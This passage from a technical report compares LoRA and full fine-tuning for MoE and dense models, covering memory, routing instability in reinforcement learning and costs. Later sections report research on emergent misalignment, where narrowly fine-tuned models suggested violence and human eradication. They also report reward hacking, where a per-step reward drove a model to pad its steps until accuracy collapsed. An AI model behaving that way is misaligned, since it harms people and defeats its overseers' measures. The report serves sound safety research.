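Fetching the next layer while the current one is being computed doubles that to about 80 GB, the whole memory of an H100. Expert parallelism avoids this by keeping each expert on a fixed GPU. At every MoE layer, the GPUs send each token's vector to the GPUs that hold its experts, then send the results back.

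This traffic is one reason training runs slower than the active parameter count suggests. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a token's vector takes 4,096 bytes. If the software sends a separate copy to each of 8 experts and back, in 48 layers and three passes (forward, recomputation and backward), each token causes 9.4 MB of traffic. That takes 21 microseconds over the links inside an H100 node or 189 microseconds over the network between nodes, compared with 66 microseconds for the token's arithmetic. Prime Intellect found that PyTorch's own exchange routine slowed sharply once the experts were spread over several nodes, and that a specialised library, DeepEP, was then much faster.

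Uneven load causes further delay. If one of eight GPUs holds busy experts and receives a quarter of the tokens instead of an eighth, the layer takes twice as long and the other seven GPUs sit idle until it finishes. A narrow fine-tuning dataset could make this worse, since the router tends to send similar tokens to the same experts. Some generation software copies busy experts onto several GPUs to spread the work.

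Mixture-of-experts models also split the work into pieces that are small for a GPU. In a batch of 4,096 tokens, each of Qwen3-30B-A3B's experts receives 256 on average. Older software ran the experts one after another in a loop. In Unsloth's benchmark of gpt-oss-20b with 8,192 tokens, a training step took 8.5 seconds with an old version of Hugging Face's Transformers library and 0.7 seconds with Unsloth's grouped computation, although some of that gain came from a faster attention program. It is safer to time a few steps before trusting an estimate based on active parameters.

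Generation falls short for a different reason. For a single rollout, the GPU reads only the active weights, 6.6 GB per token, compared with 66 GB for dense Qwen3-32B. With 64 rollouts at once, each token chooses its own experts. If all experts are equally popular, the share that at least one token chooses is

1 − (1 − 8/128)⁶⁴ = 98%

The GPU then reads nearly all 61 GB on every pass, about as much as for the dense model. The MoE model keeps its advantage when only the last few long rollouts in a batch remain, and in batches of several hundred, where arithmetic limits speed.

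### Putting LoRA on experts

Adapters on experts can be large. A LoRA adapter's size depends on the sum of a matrix's dimensions, and experts have many small matrices. At rank 64, the adapter for one expert matrix in Qwen3-30B-A3B has 64 × (2,048 + 768) = 180,224 parameters, or 11% of the matrix it modifies. The adapters for all the model's experts total 3.3 billion trained parameters.

Thinking Machines gave each expert its own adapter but divided the rank by the number of active experts, which is 8 for this model. A nominal rank of 32 becomes 4 on each expert. This keeps the ratio of adapter parameters to original parameters the same in the MoE layers as in the rest of the model. The alternatives are:

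- **The full rank on every expert.** *MinT* (2026), a paper on a training service run by the company Mind Lab, reports a 1.69 GB file for a rank-16 adapter on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is the size expected if every expert gets rank 16.
- **One shared factor.** For Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes an adapter in which all 896 experts in a layer share one of the two LoRA matrices, while each has its own version of the other.
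- **One adapter per group of experts.** Jiang (2026), in *Optimizing Reinforcement Learning at Trillion-Parameter Scale*, describes a design in which all the experts in one expert-parallel shard share an adapter.

The table applies each design to Qwen3-30B-A3B at rank 32, counting only the experts' adapters at 16 bytes per parameter. The last row assumes eight groups of 16 experts.

| Design | Adapter parameters | Memory |
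|---|---|---|
| Full rank on every expert | 1,661 million | 26.6 GB |
| One shared factor | 462 million | 7.4 GB |
| Rank divided by 8 | 208 million | 3.3 GB |
| One adapter per group | 104 million | 1.7 GB |

Adapters with the full rank on every expert don't fit on an H100 alongside the 61 GB of frozen weights unless the optimizer uses less memory, but the other designs do. Sharing an adapter forces different experts to make related changes. Thinking Machines did not compare its rule with the shared designs, so there is better support for choosing between them on memory than on quality. Leaving the experts without adapters is a poor way to save memory, because Thinking Machines found that adapters on attention alone did significantly worse on Qwen3-30B-A3B, as they did on dense Llama-3.1-8B. Unsloth leaves the router frozen by default.

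Memory use also depends on the software. The usual LoRA library for Transformers computes the full-size update BA for every expert before using it. Unsloth instead applies A and B separately to the tokens that reach each expert, which gives the same result. In Unsloth's benchmark at rank 64, Qwen3-30B-A3B with up to 8,192 tokens used 81 GB of memory instead of 105 GB.

Storing the experts in 4 bits would save far more memory, since they hold 95% of the parameters, but it causes other problems. Many quantization tools are written for ordinary linear layers, while recent versions of Transformers store all the experts of a layer as a single block, which these tools may leave in 16 bits. If the experts have been quantized, Qwen3-30B-A3B should take about 18 GB after loading, not 61 GB. Merging a finished adapter into 4-bit weights also means rounding them again, which can erase small changes.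 LMSYS avoided this by keeping the adapter separate in 16 bits. In reinforcement learning, a 4-bit generation engine also gives slightly different probabilities from a 16-bit trainer, which adds to the routing problem described next.

### Why reinforcement learning can become unstable

The rounding differences between the generation and training programs are a bigger problem in MoE models than in dense ones, because they can change which expert runs rather than only changing the output slightly. Jiang gives the example of two experts that score 0.501 and 0.499 during generation but 0.498 and 0.502 during training. The trainer then runs an expert that didn't run when the token was generated.

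In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens by generating answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B and passing the same text through the training program. About 10% of routing decisions differed. Because every token passes through 48 routers, 94% of tokens were routed differently in at least one layer.

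They also estimated the KL divergence between the two programs' token probabilities, which is zero when the distributions are identical. It was 0.0015 for the MoE model and 0.0006 for the dense Qwen3-8B. Tokens whose probability differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common in the MoE model.

Training also changes the routes. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that after a single update, about 10% of the experts chosen for the same rollout were different. Like PPO, GRPO relies on each token's probability ratio, and a change of route can make that ratio jump even if the model's general behaviour has barely changed. In Ma and colleagues' experiments with eight updates per batch of rollouts, GRPO collapsed at step 120.

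### Sequence-level ratios and route replay

GSPO, the method that Zheng and colleagues introduced, replaces the separate token ratios with one ratio for the whole response y:

s(y) = (π(y) / π_old(y))^(1/|y|)

GSPO uses the geometric mean of the token ratios. If new routes double one token's probability and halve another's, GRPO uses ratios of 2 and 0.5, while in GSPO the two changes cancel. GSPO also clips whole responses, to a range of about 0.9997 to 1.0004. On a model fine-tuned from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, GSPO trained stably without further measures and reached higher accuracy than GRPO with the same amount of compute. Ma and colleagues' GSPO run did not collapse in the set-up where GRPO did. Its best average score on four mathematics tests was 66.8%, compared with 48.8% for GRPO.

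With route replay, the generation program records which experts it chose for each token in each layer, and the trainer uses the same ones. The trainer still computes their weights gᵢ from its own current scores, so the router can continue to learn. Ma and colleagues' version, called R3, halved the KL divergence to 0.00075, close to the dense model's level, and slowed training by only 3.45%. They report that it prevented collapse and did better than GSPO. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) found that replay made previously unstable high learning rates usable.

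The records can be large. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a rollout of 32,768 tokens with 8 experts in each of 48 layers produces 12.6 million expert numbers, or 50 MB at 4 bytes each. Prime Intellect reports totals of hundreds of gigabytes in large runs. Replay is also easy to get wrong. Jiang describes a bug in which the generation software duplicated busy experts and recorded the copy's number instead of the original expert's, so the trainer followed completely wrong routes.

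Later results are less favourable to replay. *Relax* (2026), using Qwen3-30B-A3B on 16 H800s, found that replay cut the log-probability mismatch by about 38% but did not change the reward curve. *PR2* (2026) points out that recorded routes go out of date as the router learns, and tries to predict the updated routes instead. *Router Drift Control* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that replay biases the gradient, because an expert that the current router would choose receives no learning signal if the old router didn't choose it. Its method drops the 8% of responses whose routes changed most, instead of replaying routes. It combines this with truncated importance sampling, which weights each token by the ratio of its training probability to its generation probability, up to a cap.

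Their best scores with one update per batch of 2,048 rollouts were:

| Method | ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 61.2% | 77.7% | 65.2% |
| GRPO with replay | 63.0% | 74.9% | 65.4% |
| GRPO with truncated sampling | 66.1% | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Truncated sampling and dropped responses | 73.9% | 78.5% | 72.4% |

In asynchronous training, the last method beat replay by an average of 4.5 points on the two AIME tests. The scores compared are each run's highest, so small differences are unreliable. Splitting a batch has a much larger effect. When Jin and colleagues used the same 2,048 rollouts for four updates instead of one, plain GRPO's score on AIME 2024 fell from 77.7% to 62.2%.

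A small group can therefore start with one update per batch or with GSPO, and add replay if the KL divergence between the two programs grows. In the asynchronous runs of *Stale but Stable* (2026), replay helped most when combined with GSPO. A safety study should use the same remedy in every condition. Otherwise, an intervention could appear to have worked when the model lost a harmful behaviour because its routing became unstable.

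### Adapter training at a trillion parameters

Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32.6 billion are active. Jiang puts the minimum for full-parameter reinforcement learning on it at 288 A100s, with a context of only 4,000 tokens. Mind Lab trained it with LoRA on 64 H800s, which would cost $192 an hour at the working price. Those GPUs have 5.1 TB of memory in total, enough for two 16-bit copies of the weights, one for training and one for generation. The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target.

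KrASIA's *Mind Lab puts continual learning to the test with Macaron-V1* dates the run to December 2025 and reports results close to full-parameter training with about 10% of the resources. The evidence for this claim is weak, because *MinT* gives only a rising reward curve for this model, with no full-parameter run for comparison, and 64 GPUs are 22% of Jiang's minimum. The run does show that the method works at this size.

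LMSYS gives enough detail about its Kimi K3 run to work out a price. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. The run used rank-32 adapters and GRPO on 64 GB300s for 12 hours:

64 × 12 = 768 GPU-hours

That costs $2,304 at $3 per GPU-hour and about $8,300 at the late-November index price for a B300. The model went from 13 to 23 correct answers out of 30 on AIME 2024. Some of that gain may come from shorter reasoning, because both training and testing cut responses off at 4,096 tokens and counted unfinished ones as wrong. The run had only 60 steps of 64 rollouts, or 3,840 in total, so each rollout took an average of 12 minutes of GPU time. The KL divergence between the 4-bit generation engine and the 16-bit trainer stayed at about 0.002 throughout, which is higher than Ma and colleagues measured for Qwen3-30B-A3B without replay.

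A well-funded group can now do full-parameter training at nearly this scale, though it costs more per hour. Prime Intellect trained GLM-5 on software tasks with 28 H200 nodes, and each step of 256 rollouts took under five minutes. A step therefore uses at most 18.7 GPU-hours, which cost $56 at the working price and $128 at the H200 index price.

Hardware requirements may fall further. XYZ Labs' *Orbit Claims Single-Node RL Post-Training for Trillion-Parameter AI Models* reports that an open-source framework can run reinforcement learning on trillion-parameter models with eight B200s, at about $76 an hour. The eight GPUs have 1.44 TB of memory in total, but a trillion 16-bit weights take 2 TB, so the weights must be compressed or partly stored outside GPU memory.

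### Choosing a dense 32B model instead

The dense Qwen3-32B and the MoE Qwen3-30B-A3B need almost the same memory, but the dense model needs more computation. The difference hardly matters in supervised experiments. LoRA training on 10 million tokens costs about $4 on the dense model and under $1 on the MoE model, even if the MoE model runs at only 20% of peak speed. In reinforcement learning that takes thousands of GPU-hours, the difference can determine how many runs a group can afford, although generation narrows the gap.

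In return, the dense model is simpler to train and interpret. LoRA rank means the same thing throughout the model, 4-bit versions load with standard tools, and reinforcement learning has no routing mismatch to correct. Every token passes through the same weight matrices before and after training. If an MoE model's behaviour changes, the experts may have changed or tokens may be reaching different experts, and a researcher trying to locate the change has to separate these two effects.

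The larger drawback of using only a dense model is that the results may not apply to MoE models, which include most of the strongest open-weight models. A dense model cannot show whether a harmful behaviour is concentrated in a few experts, or whether a safety method still works when the routing changes. Repeating the central comparison on Qwen3-30B-A3B is a cheap check, because it comes from the same model family as the dense model and fits on the same hardware. If the results differ, the researcher would need to test the finding on a trillion-parameter MoE model before claiming that it applies there.

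## Whether LoRA matches full fine-tuning on loss and reward

LoRA makes many of these experiments affordable, but the saving is useful only if training adapters gives the same results as training every weight. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) found that LoRA performed worse than full fine-tuning in supervised training and continued pretraining, though it preserved more of the original model's abilities. *LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines, September 2025) looked for the conditions under which the two methods perform equally well.

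### Supervised training: equal until the adapter is full

Thinking Machines trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with LoRA adapters of rank 1 to 512 and with full fine-tuning. The team used data from the Tülu 3 instruction set and OpenThoughts3, a collection of reasoning traces, and made one pass over it in the main runs. They compared losses instead of benchmark scores because losses are less noisy. They also tried a range of learning rates for every condition and kept the best one, since a single learning rate could favor one method.

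At high ranks, LoRA's loss followed the same curve as full fine-tuning. At low ranks, it followed that curve at first, then decreased more slowly. The lower the rank, the sooner this slowdown began. With a 1B model, high-rank LoRA did better than full fine-tuning on one dataset and worse on the other, which may be due to chance.

The likely reason for the slowdown is that a small adapter runs out of capacity, and a rough calculation shows when to expect this. Earlier research found that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter. Typical training text has a loss of about 0.69 per token, which is 1 bit. Memorizing a dataset of D tokens therefore takes about D/2 parameters:

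| Dataset | Tokens | Parameters | Rank for an 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens | 10 million | 5 million | 2 |
| Tülu 3, at 700 tokens per example | 660 million | 330 million | 120 |
| 400,000 long reasoning traces | 8 billion | 4 billion | 1,400 |

These ranks are only a guide. Learning a general behaviour takes fewer bits than memorizing every example, so a lower rank may be enough. But a network stores 2 bits per parameter only after very long training, so an adapter's learning may slow well before it reaches that capacity. Still, most safety datasets are closer to the first row than to the others, and a rank of 32 has more than enough capacity for them.

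The last row describes a real run from Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, in which Qwen3-8B-Base received supervised training on 400,000 prompts. LoRA at rank 32 ended up 13% behind full fine-tuning on AIME 2024. The gap narrowed to 6% after a further stage in which the model wrote its own answers and a teacher model graded every token. The token count in the table is derived from the reported computation.

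### Batch size and the choice of layers

Large batches may also have hurt LoRA in that run. On 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, Thinking Machines found that LoRA's loss stayed above that of full fine-tuning when batches were large, and the gap grew with batch size. At a batch size of 32, the gap was smaller and shrank as training went on. Raising the rank did not help, probably because the gap comes from training the product BA, which is harder to optimize than a single matrix. Both methods reached their lowest loss with small batches, so little is lost by using them. A researcher who copies a large batch size from someone else's full fine-tuning run may put LoRA at a disadvantage.

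Attention-only adapters learn less well than feed-forward adapters even with the same number of parameters, so their smaller size does not explain the weakness already noted for Qwen3-30B-A3B. On Llama-3.1-8B, rank 256 on attention and rank 128 on the feed-forward blocks both give about 0.25 billion parameters, and the feed-forward adapters learned better. The result also held for supervised training on a small dataset and for reinforcement learning on MATH.

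One possible explanation is that early in training, how much training on one example changes the model's output for another depends on the dot product of their gradients. The feed-forward layers contribute most to that product because they have the most parameters in these models.

Adding attention adapters to feed-forward ones made no difference in these tests, but Dettmers and colleagues found that using both helped, so putting adapters on every matrix is the safe choice. The original LoRA paper recommended adapting only attention, and many later papers did so. Poor results in those papers may be due to adapter placement rather than a general weakness of LoRA.

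### A learning rate ten times higher

LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning in both supervised training and reinforcement learning. In a sweep over 14 Llama and Qwen models, the factor was 9.8 and did not change with model size. A researcher who uses 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning can therefore start searching around 10⁻⁴ for LoRA.

The rank hardly affects the best learning rate, which changed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512. This is because LoRA multiplies the product BA by α/r. BA is a sum of r terms, and every term has the same expected update at the first step, so dividing by r gives an average whose expected size doesn't depend on r. The early learning curves for different ranks were so similar that the team worried a bug was making the software ignore the rank.

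The factor of ten has no good explanation. Treating full-rank LoRA as equivalent to full fine-tuning gives a predicted ratio of the hidden size divided by 2α, which is 64 for Llama-3.1-8B with the α of 32 that Thinking Machines used.

Short runs need an even higher learning rate. B starts at zero, so changes to A have almost no effect at first, and the effective learning rate rises as B grows. For runs of up to about 100 steps, the team suggests about 15 times the full fine-tuning rate, though they call the evidence anecdotal. Many safety experiments are this short. For example, one pass over 3,000 examples with a batch size of 32 takes 94 steps.

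Published LoRA learning rates are hard to compare unless the papers also report α, because with Adam, doubling α and halving the learning rate of B gives practically the same training run.

### Reinforcement learning at rank 1

LoRA did better in reinforcement learning, where even rank 1 reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise of such runs. Thinking Machines trained the Llama-3.1-8B base model on GSM8K and MATH with a simple policy gradient method that compares each reward with the group average, as GRPO does. They avoided Qwen because its pretraining data had already improved its math performance, which makes it harder to see what reinforcement learning adds. LoRA also worked well over a wider range of learning rates than full fine-tuning.

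A later experiment trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath, a larger and harder set of problems, with up to 8,192 tokens per response. Training progressed almost identically with every LoRA rank and with full fine-tuning, and scores on AIME 2024 and 2025 were also similar. With both methods, responses grew longer as the model learned to check its work and backtrack.

Other groups have reported similar results. Hugging Face's documentation for its TRL training library shows a 500-step GRPO run on SmolLM3-3B in which rank-1 LoRA followed the reward curve of full fine-tuning. The learning rates were 10⁻⁵ for LoRA and 10⁻⁶ for full fine-tuning. The comparison covers only training reward, so it doesn't show whether the two models did equally well on new problems. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* reports that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small datasets in both supervised and reinforcement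 learning, and that LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times higher.

In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) trained small reasoning models with LoRA and reinforcement learning, the best of them for about $9. Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) report in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* that Tina's rewards followed those of full-parameter GRPO even at very low ranks. At $9 per run, five repeats with different seeds would cost about $45, less than the cost of using two H100 nodes for an hour.

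### About one bit per rollout

Thinking Machines had expected rank 1 to be enough, because a reward contains very little information. In a policy gradient method, each rollout contributes this update:

update = advantage × gradient of log π(y)

Here π(y) is the probability the model assigns to its own response y. The gradient depends only on the model and the text it wrote, so all the update's information about the grader comes from the advantage. An advantage that can take n different values carries at most log₂ n bits, which is about one bit for a grader that only passes or fails a response.

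The MATH runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each:

10,000 × 32 = 320,000 bits

A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has nearly 3 million parameters, which gives it ample capacity. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts would carry at most 5.3 million bits of information. Thinking Machines predict that LoRA could also reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero's result, but they did not test this.

The true amount is often smaller. If a model succeeds in 1% of its rollouts, each carries only 0.08 bits on average. The reward-hacking runs on Qwen3-4B had 51,200 rollouts, or about 51,200 bits with a pass-or-fail reward. Their rank-32 adapters had about 66 million parameters, so by this argument a much lower rank would have had enough capacity.

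The argument puts an upper limit on how much a run can learn from the reward, but does not show that the run will learn it efficiently. A change that takes few bits to describe can also have a high rank. For example, doubling every weight in a matrix takes few bits to describe, but the change has the same rank as the matrix itself, so a rank-1 adapter cannot make it. Only experiments can show whether useful changes tend to have a low rank. The argument also assumes a single reward at the end of each rollout. Rewards for each step or token could carry far more information.

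### Training 13 parameters

The 320,000 bits are an upper limit, and a model may need far fewer. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced a method called TinyLoRA that can train even fewer parameters than rank-1 LoRA. It changes each weight matrix as follows:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from a singular value decomposition of W, which finds the directions in which W acts most strongly. TinyLoRA keeps the top two and freezes them. Each P is a fixed random 2 × 2 matrix, so training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which all layers can share.

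GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K to 91% by training just 13 parameters (26 bytes). Supervised training with 13 parameters reached 83%. The size of GRPO's gain is uncertain because the paper gives the untrained model's score as 76% in the text but 88.2% in a table whose baselines come from another group's work.

Morris and colleagues also trained on harder problems and averaged the scores on six mathematics tests. The first and last rows again come from the other group:

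| Trained parameters | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Math |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 13 | 50.1 | – |
| 196 | 53.2 | 43.7 |
| 100,352 | 54.6 | 55.0 |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2 | 59.5 |

Training 196 parameters gave the Instruct model 87% of the gain from full fine-tuning, but gave the Math model only 29%. The number of parameters needed depends on the starting model. Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models to reach the same performance, possibly because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems.

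Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits, while the GSM8K run had about 90,000 rollouts. Training therefore used very little of the information the rewards could have provided. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model could already do the mathematics and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. Similarly, in safety experiments, if a tiny adapter is enough to produce a harmful behaviour, the model could probably do most of it before training.

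### Denser rewards

If capacity depends on information, a run with more frequent rewards should need a higher rank. Gernitis, in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 course project at Stanford, tested this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base with MATH problems. One reward scored only the final answer, another scored each reasoning step, and a third compared each token with the predictions of a larger model. The project used five ranks and full fine-tuning with three seeds each, for a total of 54 runs and about 150 H200-hours, or $450 at the working price. Some of the average accuracies were:

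| | Final answer | Each step, at its peak | Each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 55.0% | 46.7% | 42.7% |
| Rank 4 | 46.7% | 50.0% | 40.7% |
| Rank 256 | 54.7% | 51.0% | 43.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 55.3% | 48.3% | 42.0% |

With all three rewards, rank 1 did about as well as full fine-tuning. The low score for rank 4 in the first column doesn't fit the pattern, but that may be chance, since there were only 100 test problems. Gernitis concludes that the information in the reward does not determine the rank needed.

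The runs were too short to support that conclusion. Each had 1,600 rollouts of at most 1,536 tokens, which is at most about 2.5 million tokens, or 2.5 million bits at one bit per token. A rank-1 adapter for this model has about 1.1 million parameters and can store about 2.2 million bits, so by the information argument, rank 1 should also be roughly sufficient. A real test would need at least ten times as many rollouts.

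In a result directly relevant to safety research, rewarding each step led to reward hacking. The model wrote more and more steps until it stopped giving answers, and accuracy fell to zero. This happened with full fine-tuning and with LoRA at every rank, so in this case LoRA reproduced the failure as well as the improvement.

### Where LoRA fell behind

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SRPO*, also used a reward for every token. Their method asks a model to write notes on its own mistakes, then trains it to answer as if it had read those notes. LoRA came close to full fine-tuning but never reached it:

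| | 8B, AIME 2024 | 8B, MATH-500 | 32B, AIME 2024 | 32B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 73.3 | 81.2 | 82.0 | 87.3 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 71.7 | 80.1 | 79.7 | 86.0 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 70.0 | 79.4 | 78.3 | 85.1 |

On AIME with the 8B model, rank 128 reached 97.8% of the full fine-tuning score. The difference is half a problem out of 30, which means little by itself, but full fine-tuning scored higher in all four columns. The adapters may have covered only part of the model. Liu and colleagues say they put adapters on all attention and feed-forward layers, but they report 104 million trained parameters at rank 128, and covering every matrix of Qwen3-8B would take about 350 million. The learning rate may also have been too low if LoRA used the paper's general rate of 10⁻⁵.

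LoRA fell further short when Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on reasoning traces for programming problems. At rank 8, it substantially lowered the model's scores on two programming tests and did significantly worse than full fine-tuning. They had expected LoRA to protect existing abilities because it leaves most weights unchanged. They suggest that even small updates can damage a reasoning model, and that adapting to another model's style may take larger changes than LoRA can make.

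This run was far outside the conditions in which LoRA had matched full fine-tuning. It made nine passes over 80,000 traces, which averaged more than 7,500 tokens each and totaled over 600 million. A rank-8 adapter for this model can store about 44 million bits, less than a tenth of what the calculation above would require. The batch size of 128 was also large. Full fine-tuning on the team's better data lowered scores at first too, and the scores recovered only by the third pass. With an adapter that learns more slowly, they might not have recovered by the end of the run.

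Some other kinds of adapter may do better than standard LoRA. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 12 methods on mathematical reasoning. Three variants consistently beat standard LoRA: DoRA, which trains the size and direction of the weights separately; AdaLoRA, which gives some matrices more rank than others; and MiSS, which reuses one small trained matrix across parts of a larger one. Methods that initialize A and B from a singular value decomposition of the original weights sometimes failed badly. The study also found that adapters can be too small to learn well, which is hard to reconcile with the rank-1 results elsewhere. The Thinking Machines results cover only standard LoRA, so a group that switches to one of these variants should repeat its comparison with full fine-tuning.

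### How far the model moves

Two models can earn the same reward after moving very different distances from the original. Rottman and colleagues derived a limit on this distance, measured as the KL divergence between the model's probabilities before and after training:

KL ≤ μeᵘ, where the exponent u equals μ, and μ = √(rk) × (‖B₀‖ ‖ΔA‖ + ‖A₀‖ ‖ΔB‖)

Here k is the size of the layer's input, A₀ and B₀ are the starting adapter matrices, ΔA and ΔB are their changes, and ‖·‖ measures the size of a matrix. The limit grows with the rank r, so a low-rank adapter should stay closer to the original model. The derivation covers a single layer that makes yes-or-no predictions. It also assumes that both matrices start with random values, although B normally starts at zero, and it omits the factor α/r.

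In 300-step GRPO runs on three models of 1B to 3B, the divergence grew about tenfold from small to large ranks, while accuracy barely changed. When Gemma-3-1B was trained without the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model, the reward fell to zero under full fine-tuning, but LoRA at rank 16 kept nearly the same reward as with the penalty.

The learning rate may explain much of this. Rottman and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁶ throughout, although the best rate for LoRA is usually about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning may therefore have collapsed only because the rate was too high for it. They also ran each condition with only one seed. Until someone repeats the comparison with tuned learning rates, it isn't safe to assume that LoRA and full fine-tuning would give the same result in a study of how far a model drifts during training.

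### The conditions for a match

The evidence that LoRA equals full fine-tuning applies to runs with these features:

- **Adapters on every weight matrix**, or at least on the feed-forward and expert layers.
- **Enough capacity for the data.** In supervised training, the number of adapter parameters should be at least about half the number of training tokens.
- **Small batches**, of about 32 examples in supervised training.
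- **A separately tuned learning rate**, starting from ten times the full fine-tuning rate, or 15 times for very short runs.
- **In reinforcement learning, one reward per rollout for a correct answer.** The main tests used mathematics problems, 8B models and, on DeepMath, responses of at most 8,192 tokens.

LoRA needs about two-thirds of the arithmetic per step that full fine-tuning does, so under these conditions it also reaches a given loss faster. There is much less evidence for software agents, learned reward models and reasoning over tens of thousands of tokens. The supervised comparisons measured average loss, and two models with the same average loss can respond differently to prompts unlike their training data.

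## Emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-32B under LoRA and full fine-tuning

Many safety experiments measure how a model generalizes to prompts unlike its training text, and two models with equal loss can generalize differently. Emergent misalignment is a good test case because a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples starts to misbehave on unrelated questions.

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on ordinary coding requests answered with code that contained undisclosed security holes, such as overly permissive file settings. The trained model then suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated human eradication, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. About 20% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, compared with 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model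 that Betley's team trained with rank-32 LoRA.

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) ran the insecure-code experiment on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. LoRA reproduced emergent misalignment, but full fine-tuning produced almost none.

### The same data on one GPU and on eight

Both methods started from the same weights and made one pass over the same 6,000 examples, 8 per step for 750 steps. The prompt template was the same, and the loss covered only the completions. A control group of models trained on secure answers to the same requests. The main differences were:

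| | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Trained parameters | 268 million (rank 32) | 32 billion |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Hardware | one GB10 | eight H100s |
| Examples on each GPU at once | 8 | 1 |
| Memory before activations | 69 GB | 64 GB per GPU |

By the memory counts in the earlier sections, full fine-tuning uses about 68 GB of each GPU's 80 GB. Activations, logits and the weights collected for each layer take up only about 4 GB of that, because examples had at most 1,024 tokens. The next model in the family has 72 billion parameters and would need 1,152 GB in total, so Drake and Eberstadt could not extend the comparison to it.

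For LoRA, processing eight full-length examples at once adds 17 GB, which brings the total to 86 GB. That exceeds an H100's memory but fits in the 128 GB shared by the processor and GPU of the GB10, the chip in a small Nvidia desktop machine. For a later control run on one H100, Drake and Eberstadt processed one example at a time and summed the gradients over eight, which lowers the total to about 71 GB.

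The 6,000 examples contain at most 6.1 million tokens, so full fine-tuning takes about one H100-hour of computation, or $3.

LoRA's learning rate is below the usual ten times the rate for full fine-tuning, but these runs used rank-stabilized LoRA, which multiplies BA by α/√r instead of α/r. With α = 64 and r = 32, the multiplier is 11.3 instead of 2, which has much the same effect as a higher learning rate.

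To measure misalignment, Drake and Eberstadt sampled 100 answers to each of Betley's eight open-ended questions, none of which were about code. A Qwen3 model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Its verdicts matched GPT-4o's on 97.8% of 678 test answers and a human rater's on 88% of 200. The rates below are shares of all answers. Betley's team reported shares of coherent answers only, which gives slightly higher figures.

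### Misaligned answers by method, data and rank

Each insecure-code rate in the table pools 3,200 answers from four runs with different seeds. Each medical rate comes from one run. Instruct means Alibaba's chat version of the model, and base means the version before any chat training.

| Training data | Starting model | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | instruct | 3.41% | 0.34% |
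| Insecure code | base | 1.84% | 0.06% |
| Bad medical advice | instruct | 25.1% | 22.1% |
| Bad medical advice | base | 28.5% | 21.3% |
| Good medical advice | instruct | 0.25% | 1.00% |

With LoRA, fine-tuning the instruct model on insecure code produced 3.31 percentage points more misalignment than fine-tuning it on secure code (95% interval 0.84 to 6.28). With full fine-tuning, the difference was 0.16 points, and its interval included zero. The LoRA effect appeared in four of five runs.

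When trained on bad medical advice, where the harm is explicit in the text, the model gave misaligned answers more than a fifth of the time under both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning therefore does not protect against emergent misalignment in general. LoRA would seem a fair substitute for full fine-tuning in a comparison that used only medical advice, but not in one that used only insecure code.

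Within LoRA, higher ranks gave results closer to full fine-tuning. In single runs on insecure code, the misalignment rate was 10.4% at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. The 7B and 14B models from the same family showed no such pattern and stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. A group that first tried the experiment on a 7B model to save money would probably have dropped it.

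### Learning rate, trainer and training loss

Rank is only part of the explanation for that pattern. Drake and Eberstadt repeated ranks 1 and 64 at three learning rates. The rows below are in order of falling training loss:

| Rank | Learning rate | Misaligned answers | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0% | 0.254 |
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 10.4% | 0.198 |
| 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.8% | 0.179 |
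| 64 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.1% | 0.155 |
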